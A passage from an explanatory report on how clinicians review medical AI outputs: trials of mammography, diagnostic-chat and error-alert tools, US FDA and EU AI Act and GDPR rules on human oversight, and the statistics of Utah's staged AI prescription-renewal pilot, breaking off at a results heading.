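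Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with the group without AI, radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers (17.6% when they read everything) and called back 15% fewer women. Those figures are fair evidence for skipping some readings, but the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and the software had tagged more of the examinations they read with it as normal (59.4% against 53.3%). The researchers adjusted for this statistically.

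### AI drafts and a physician signs

Many physicians already supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients and propose a plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) adapts this arrangement for AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis. In the "guardrailed" version, the AI interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate AI component checks each reply for such advice and revises it if needed.

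After the interview, the AI writes a note with the patient's history, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the note and the message beside the full transcript. She can edit both before she either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do this hours after the interview, since the patient gets no individual advice until she approves it.

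The researchers tested the system on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Each actor also went through the same scenario with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians also had to withhold advice, and they wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing whether the interviewer was a person or an AI. Independent physicians then rated the results.

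The AI's notes led to better outcomes on most measures. An automated grader found that its top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The independent physicians rated the reviewer's final decision as appropriate in 50% of the AI's cases, compared with 40% and 28.3% in the two human groups. Even 50% is a poor result for decisions that a doctor must answer for. The comparison probably underrates the human groups, because doctors normally explain their thinking as they go along and the task was unfamiliar to them.

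The reviewing physicians approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits tended to improve the human groups' diagnoses, but Vedadi and colleagues point out that the difference could partly be regression towards the mean, since the AI's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. The reviewers also had no special training for the task and may have wanted different things from a note than the raters did. But they improved the AI's recommendations for follow-up and consistently corrected details it had made up or got wrong.

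Reviewing a case from the AI took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a case from the human groups because the AI wrote longer notes, and physicians found the editing hard work. They would save more time if they only had to read and sign.

This arrangement can fail before the physician opens the file. If the AI never asks about a symptom, neither the note nor the transcript will contain it. The AI covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the scenarios' checklists, more than either human group, although good clinicians would not ask about every one. The AI can also miss symptoms the patient does report. In one case, it overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then listed the absence of such pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The note would have seemed coherent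 to a physician who didn't check it against the transcript.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested AMIE with real patients and found that its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of primary care physicians, although AMIE had no access to the patients' records. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions a nationwide randomised study that is still under way.

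The 2026 feasibility study took place in one academic primary care practice, and it calls for larger comparisons before anyone draws conclusions about safety.

### The clinician acts and AI warns

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician makes the decisions and an AI tool called AI Consult checks for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As a clinical officer finishes each part of the patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, AI Consult sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician may open, or red for a safety problem. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

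*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 records. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That amounts to about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

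Penda randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic, but not the patients. The two groups of visits differed somewhat by location, although adjusting for clinic and patient characteristics hardly changed the results for diagnosis and treatment. A bigger problem is that Penda also coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, so the results reflect the software and the coaching together. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

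Coaching seems to have mattered a great deal. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as in the other group, where the software ran without showing its alerts. Clinicians often dismissed the warnings. After Penda improved the software and began coaching, the share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be due to chance.

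Reducing errors in the records does not necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, and any benefit is probably modest. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group.

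An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The panel judged their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Automation bias was evidently not the main problem. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see how it worked in routine care. They suggest that uneven use may have weakened its effect on patients.

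More alerts would not necessarily help. In early tests at Penda, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, causing a string of irrelevant pop-ups. Red alerts about incomplete histories were also so frequent that Penda relaxed the criteria. Relaxing criteria spares clinicians some false alarms but risks missing a real problem. The model also receives only what the clinician typed, so it cannot warn about a swollen leg that she did not notice or record.

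### What the clinician sees, and when

An AI output can affect a clinician differently depending on how it appears on screen. Designers most often try adding an explanation, showing how uncertain the output is, or delaying the output until the clinician has formed her own view.

Explanations have the weakest support, because they can make even a wrong answer more convincing. In the AMIE study, the AI justified its list of diagnoses, and physicians often deleted the justification to shorten the note. Vedadi and colleagues cite research in which long written explanations made decision support take more mental effort to use. AI Consult gives a reason with each alert, but neither Penda study compared alerts with and without reasons.

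The trial of traffic-light warnings for physicians using ChatGPT provides better evidence for displaying uncertainty. However, the colours have to reflect the actual risk of error. At Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of the visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended with yellow and 20.5% of those that ended with green. For test orders, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. About a third of the treatment plans with a green signal contained an error. The physicians who rated these visits often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a clinician who checked less carefully whenever the signal was green would miss many errors.

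Labels can also change how long radiologists spend on an examination. German radiologists averaged 39 seconds on examinations the AI labeled normal and 67 seconds on the others. Some of the difference must come from the images, because a plainly normal mammogram takes less time to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to the label.

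Delaying the AI's answer did not help overall in the heart-sound experiment. The German software delayed its alert in a narrower set of cases, showing it only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal that it rated highly suspicious. It displayed 2,233 alerts among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted about half of them, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. The alert therefore looks valuable, but the delay itself may have contributed nothing, because no comparison group saw the same information before reading the images.

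An alert can also come too late. Penda first considered running its checks when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda moved the checks to when the clinician finishes a section of the record, but slow responses still delayed the warnings, so its engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. They had also added the green tick because, without one, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

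## How US and EU law define adequate review

Neither US nor EU law specifies what share of AI errors a reviewing clinician must catch. US law can exempt software from regulation as a medical device if its developer intends clinicians to check the basis for its advice. EU law requires human oversight in addition to other safety measures. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign suitable staff to oversee it, but neither duty applies to AI in medical devices until August 2028. Other rules cover AI evidence about medicines, insurers' refusals and discrimination between patients.

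### Software that escapes US device regulation

If software counts as a medical device in the United States, the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective before anyone sells it. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency reads the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

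1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
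4. It aims to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The tool that reads Helen's chest scan fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it is a device however carefully her radiologist checks its findings. A program that suggested follow-up from the radiologist's written report could be exempt. FDA makes a similar distinction for measurements. One blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that searches them for low glucose is a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between single results and patterns, and it treats software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a device.

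The first criterion is a poor guide to whether a clinician can check the software's output. A radiologist can look at the same image the software analyzed, while a doctor who reads a recommendation based on dozens of studies may have no practical way to confirm it. The criterion mainly preserves FDA's authority over products it has long regulated.

The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers. A symptom checker for Helen to use at home would therefore be a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software.

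A developer can still sell software that fails a criterion, but has to follow FDA's rules for devices. Software that meets all four criteria reaches clinicians without FDA checking whether its advice is good, so the clinician's opportunity to review the advice in effect replaces FDA's review of the product.

### What a clinician needs to see

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the developer state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. It also recommends that the developer list the information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.

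The third recommendation is that the developer describe the software's method in plain language, whether that is an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. The developer should also describe the data and the results of validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether her patients resemble the people in those studies. Lastly, the output for each patient should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

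The last item may matter most in a busy clinic. Suppose software suggests treatment options for Helen based partly on her kidney function, and her last kidney test is three years old. A doctor who sees only the options cannot know that. If the screen shows the test date, the doctor can order a new test before prescribing.

FDA's guidance is not binding, but its examples show what the agency expects. In one, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the fourth criterion because the doctor can open the full study reports and see how strong each study is and which studies best match the patient. In another, software ranks approved treatments for depression in much the same way, but FDA considers it a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

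A third example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly identifies its users and purpose. It still fails, because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used or which parts drove the recommendation. She also cannot find out how the training cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, so despite their number, she cannot tell whether they included patients like hers.

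Disclosures on this scale could overwhelm the people they are for. FDA now advises developers to put the most relevant information first and make the rest available on request. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, write that the disclosures in the previous guidance (2022) seemed almost impossible to provide. They welcome the change because developers can now describe a complex or proprietary algorithm in more general terms. But a more general description gives doctors less to check the advice against.

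Language models fit this scheme badly. The law firm Covington points out that FDA has not explained how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. If a chatbot cites a guideline, a doctor can confirm that it supports the advice, but not that it led the model to give that advice. Perhaps that should not matter if the advice is well supported, but FDA also wants her to understand how the software applied its logic to her patient. A model's own account of its reasoning may not be reliable enough for that.

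### Risk over years and risk in the next 24 hours

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a marker of strain on the heart. But a program that does the same thing for the next 24 hours remains a device and a focus of FDA's oversight.

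Suppose the first program shows that a patient has a high cardiovascular risk over the next ten years. His doctor can ask whether he really stopped smoking, repeat a blood pressure reading that looks odd, and read the validation study before he comes back to discuss treatment. If the second program shows that he may have a heart attack before tomorrow evening, she has to decide within minutes whether to admit him, even though both programs may use the same inputs and give her the same information.

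FDA draws the same distinction between other types of software. Its leniency can cover software that directs patients with chronic back pain to a type of care, but not software for acute back pain after an injury. It can also cover software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. However, a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care, is a device.

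Many predictions fall between these examples. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA gives no cut-off between 24 hours and the long term, so a developer whose software predicts heart attacks over the next month cannot be sure whether FDA would consider it time-critical. FDA also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, but does not specify how far ahead the software predicts.

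Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* also objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. This is a fair criticism of FDA's footnote, but the experiments with heart sounds, mammograms and language models provide better support for the concern itself. Those experiments did not test FDA's more specific claim that urgency makes automation bias worse, though that claim is plausible.

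Having enough time may not ensure adequate review, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled many physicians who had time to check them. FDA also considers the urgency of the medical decision but not the clinician's workload, so a long-term risk calculator can qualify for leniency even if the doctor using it has ninety seconds for each patient.

### When software gives only one answer

In its 2022 guidance, FDA treated software that gave a single, specific answer as a device and expected exempt software to offer a list of options. According to Covington, developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense. Listing two worse antibiotics does not help a doctor whose patient needs a particular one.

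FDA has relaxed this position. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, though the professional still has to review, revise and finalise that diagnosis.

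Such software still fails the third criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out in discussing an earlier version, dated 6 January, with the same policy. FDA is only choosing not to act, and it can reverse that decision. Cooley says these tools "can be considered non-device", which overstates their legal protection. Covington adds that FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate" or explained how a developer should assess it.

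Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. They ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety and note that it made these changes without seeking public comment.

The policy is also somewhat circular, because judging whether only one option is appropriate is part of the doctor's job. The lupus patient's medical team suspected a failing medication. If software had made the same mistake and treated lupus as highly improbable, it would not have displayed lupus, and the doctor would have had to think of it unprompted. A list of alternatives might have helped, although doctors can ignore the lower entries. The trials with planted errors did not compare single answers with lists, so they don't measure how much protection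 a list provides.

### Intended review and actual review

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so software with excellent disclosures can be exempt even if no doctor ever opens them. If a hospital later finds that its doctors accept 99.8% of the recommendations within four seconds, that alone does not make the software a device.

One reason for this approach is that FDA regulates products, while state licensing boards and the courts deal with how doctors practise. Another is that a developer has little control over what a doctor reads before clicking "accept". But under this approach, nobody has to measure whether the review works, before or after the software goes on sale.

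FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. For a demanding test, a developer could plant errors in some recommendations, as researchers did in the ChatGPT trials, and count both the errors that users correct and the sound advice that they reject. FDA does not specify such a test or a passing score.

### The provider's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight, as well as risk management, good data, accuracy and other safeguards. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both.

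The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

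Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice the AI's decline, which shows how demanding the first of these could be. A provider that took Article 14 seriously would have to give users a way to notice such a change, perhaps by showing them the AI's recent accuracy alongside the figure from validation. To measure recent accuracy, someone would have to establish the correct answers for a sample of recent cases.

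The second duty is unusual because it puts a concept from psychology into law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also expects that a duty to make people aware of something will be hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that the manual covers automation bias, but cannot tell from the manual whether anyone resists it. Even the trained physicians in the first ChatGPT trial often followed planted errors, while case-by-case warnings improved scores in the later trial. Providers may therefore reduce the bias more by changing what appears on the screen than by adding to the manual.

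Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve each output. For a system that handles routine cases alone, oversight could include monitoring and a stop button. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, than for cancer diagnosis. Two qualified people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

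### The hospital's duties in the EU

Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer, here the hospital, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not compare this year's reviews with last year's to see whether its radiologists had gradually become worse at catching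 errors, as the colonoscopy study suggests they might. Automatic logs may not record much about the reviewers, so a hospital that wants evidence of their work should also record overrides and how long each review took.

Together, Articles 14 and 26 nearly match the conditions for meaningful review that van de Sande and colleagues proposed. They cover knowledge, authority and the practical ability to intervene, but neither mentions time. A court or regulator may one day read "necessary support" to include enough time for each case. However, Article 26 also preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources, and it does not expressly prevent a manager from assigning one well-trained and fully authorised doctor to review 400 outputs in an afternoon.

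Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only if the system's use is listed in Annex III. That list includes the triage of emergency patients. The tool that reads Helen's scan qualifies as high-risk separately, as a medical device, so Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell her about it unless its use also appears in Annex III.

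### Later dates and older systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. For AI in medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For the uses in Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027. The EU said that technical standards were late and that member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time. Those standards matter for human oversight because Article 14 gives no testable definition of "effectively overseen". AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has written its own guideline on the article.

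Many systems will be exempt from these duties even after 2028. If a provider puts a model on the EU market before the deadline, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold after the deadline. If the company behind Helen's scan tool sells its first copy in March 2028, a private hospital could buy the same tool in 2031, and neither would have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 as long as the design stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. This may include many public hospitals.

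The exemption lets hospitals keep tools that work. But it also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make errors easier for a radiologist to see.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's training and the setting in which they use AI. Before the 2026 regulation weakened this duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The law now states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

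### Overlap with medical-device law

AI-enabled devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation or its counterpart for laboratory tests. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an independent body to assess that device before sale. Most AI-enabled devices need this assessment, but manufacturers can certify some low-risk devices themselves. The 2026 regulation also excludes AI components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

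Manufacturers object to having two sets of rules. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the developer to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety, and the association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add paperwork but no meaningful safety check.

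This argument is reasonable for requirements that the two laws share, but human oversight is a weak example of duplication. According to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, the Medical Devices Regulation has no human oversight requirement of its own. Device law also deals mainly with manufacturers, so it is a weaker substitute for Article 26, which concerns the hospital's staff.

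In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so each sector's own law has to incorporate the relevant requirements. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply in full. The Commission can limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. If device law has no oversight requirement, the Commission will find it hard to justify limiting Article 14.

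The proposal to move devices is still under consideration in a separate revision of device law. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support it, while some want stronger powers to add AI requirements to device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's proposal for the revision as a whole. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports an agreement on the device rules at a meeting of EU health ministers on 8 December. In June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

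The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers either to drop the move or to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements and Article 26 into device law. The second option needs to mention Article 26 explicitly because the EU left it out when it moved machinery to Section B. In that case, the EU told the Commission to carry over the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and several other provisions. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices, providers would still have to make oversight possible, but hospitals could lose the AI Act's duty to assign competent people to do it.

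Germany's TÜV-Verband, which represents testing and certification bodies, also warned against removing devices from the AI Act in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, it criticises the member states' position on the wider reform for reducing independent checks. Its members sell these checks and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so both groups have a financial interest. The German doctors' proposal is easier to defend on its merits because it would allow a single device law while keeping the hospital's duties.

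### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a separate EU law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which the organisation may use in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. The 2026 regulation leaves the GDPR unchanged.

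Under 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated when a human is involved. Otherwise, the word would be easy to exploit. Oversight should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without influencing it does not count.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a harder case, in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for details, it disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

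The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all consumer loan applicants with poor scores. Any other reading would have left a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

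Suppose that Helen's hospital buys software that scores the urgency of referrals to its lung clinic. An administrator gives anyone who scores below 30 an appointment in six months. If Helen scores 28 and nobody looks at her symptoms, the score has in effect determined how long she waits. The judgment was about credit contracts, so it is not certain to apply here, but the reasoning fits. Helen could argue that the score was the decision and that the software's supplier, as well as the hospital, had duties to her.

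The court did not say how often a person must follow a score before she "draws strongly" on it. An agreement rate cannot settle this, because a doctor who follows the software in 98% of cases may be approving everything without looking, or may be examining each case and finding that the software is usually right. Evidence about what she read, how long she took and what she changed would help distinguish the two.

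The judgment is also in tension with the evidence on accuracy. When an AI is right much more often than its reviewer, patients may do best if the reviewer usually defers to it. But the more the reviewer defers, the stronger the case that the software is making the decision. Article 22 has exceptions, so the arrangement could still be allowed, but the hospital could then need Helen's explicit consent or a specific law, and it might have to offer her a less accurate human decision. Helen might still reasonably want one if the software lacks important information about her.

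### China's restriction on automatic prescriptions

China regulates online prescribing more directly. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules on supervising online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally. They prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace the doctor in providing care.

US and EU law mostly set conditions for software that contributes to a decision, while this rule reserves the decision for a doctor. It is easier to enforce than Article 14, because an inspector only has to find out whether a doctor wrote the prescription. It would also rule out the arrangement Utah is testing, even if the AI's renewals proved safer than doctors'.

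China's rule covers online care but does not settle every case there. Its wording seems to allow an AI tool to suggest a drug that the doctor then enters herself, but it is doubtful that a tool may fill in the whole form for her to sign. A doctor can write the prescription herself, as required, and still copy the software's suggestion without thought, so the rule, like those in the US and EU, does not ensure that her review catches errors.

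### Who must do what

The last column lists evidence that could demonstrate compliance. The laws do not require most of it, and the US exemption itself imposes no duties on clinicians or hospitals.

| Who | Main duty | When | How compliance could be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer that wants the exemption | Meet all four criteria, including letting clinicians review the basis for recommendations | Now | Disclosures on screen and in the labelling; a test of how many wrong recommendations the intended users correct |
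| US developer whose software is a device | Meet FDA's device requirements, unless FDA chooses not to enforce them | Now | FDA authorisation where the law requires it; validation studies |
| EU provider of an AI medical device | Design the system for effective human oversight (Article 14) | 2 August 2028; for older models, generally only after a significant design change | Tests of whether users notice malfunctions, resist wrong advice and can stop the system |
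| EU hospital that uses such a device | Assign competent, trained, authorised and supported staff; monitor the system; keep logs (Article 26) | As for the provider | Staff rotas, training records, time per case, and records of overrides and incidents |
| EU providers and deployers of any AI system | Support AI literacy among staff | Now | Training suited to each role, with checks of what staff learned |
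| European Commission | Specify where device law can limit the AI Act's requirements | By 2 August 2027 | Published legal acts that identify the equivalent protection |
| EU organisation that makes solely automated decisions with significant effects | Have a legal basis and provide the required safeguards, such as human intervention (GDPR) | Now | Consent records or the authorising law; records of challenges and how often a person changed the result |
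| Doctor providing online care in China | Write prescriptions personally, without automatic generation by AI | Since 2022 | Identity checks and system records of who entered each prescription |

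## Removing physician review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

US and EU law set conditions for clinicians' review of AI but do not require anyone to measure how well that review works. Utah's agreement with Doctronic ties review to results. Physicians check every renewal at first, then fewer as evidence of safety builds up. Utah and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. The value of this approach depends on how much can be proved at each stage and on who does the checking.

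### A renewal from start to finish

Suppose Helen also has diabetes and takes metformin, one of roughly 190 drugs on Doctronic's list. Under the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, she creates an account, proves her identity through an outside verification service, and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it can't do this, it gives her an email address for technical support.

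Next, the software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. If Helen's doctor has changed the dose since the date on the bottle, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise, the software asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests she needs.

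The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and the list contains no controlled substances. The software must escalate a case that is complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. Helen and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI.

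Each of these routes to a physician depends on someone or something detecting a problem. If Helen's kidneys have begun to fail and she doesn't know it, her bottle, her pharmacy record and her answers may all look normal.

### Three phases and a changed threshold

Physicians review renewals in advance in phase one and review all of them afterwards in phase two. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

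Published accounts differ on when phase one ends. Under the signed agreement, phase one covers the first 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state has since changed the rule. The pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move.

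The new rule is safer for less common drugs. Under the old one, 250 renewals, mostly of blood pressure tablets, could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. But the new rule counts prescriptions rather than patients, and Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Physicians would learn less from 250 prescriptions for 100 people than from 250 prescriptions for 250 people, because a patient who forgets to mention an illness may forget it every time.

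The amount of review in phase two is also uncertain. The agreement requires physicians to review all decisions for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reported in August that Doctronic would check 10% of cases. A 10% check would remove most of the evidence that phase two is supposed to provide.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^250. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to roughly that level. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit for the event's rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

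| Cases with no serious error | Highest compatible rate | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Under the original plan, phases one and two together would cover 1,250 patients. If each patient had one renewal and the system made no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still be 24 in every 10,000 renewals. That rate might be acceptable, since physicians also make mistakes on renewals, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to measure the physicians' error rate for comparison.

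The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, the error rate could still be as high as about 2.4% after 250 cases in which they found none. In the pilot's first months, physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they were no more likely than the software to detect a problem like Helen's.

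### What a monthly sample can find

Once phase three begins, most renewals will reach patients without a physician having reviewed them. If one of 1,000 renewals in a month contains a serious error, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it, and a 10% sample has a 10% chance. If this happens every month for a year, the chance of finding at least one of the twelve errors is 46% with a 5% sample and 72% with a 10% sample.

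Sampling would be even worse at showing that the system had deteriorated. If the error rate doubled, a year of 5% samples would contain 1.2 serious errors on average instead of 0.6, and nobody could reliably tell that difference from chance.

Reviewing a sample of interviews works for common faults. If the software failed to ask about allergies in one interview out of ten, a review of 50 interviews would almost certainly reveal it. For rare and dangerous errors, physicians could review every renewal of the riskiest drugs, or the state could check whether patients end up in hospital after a renewal. Doctronic plans to have a language model check all patient conversations, including those that physicians skip, but that model would lack the same information.

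### Results from January to September 2026

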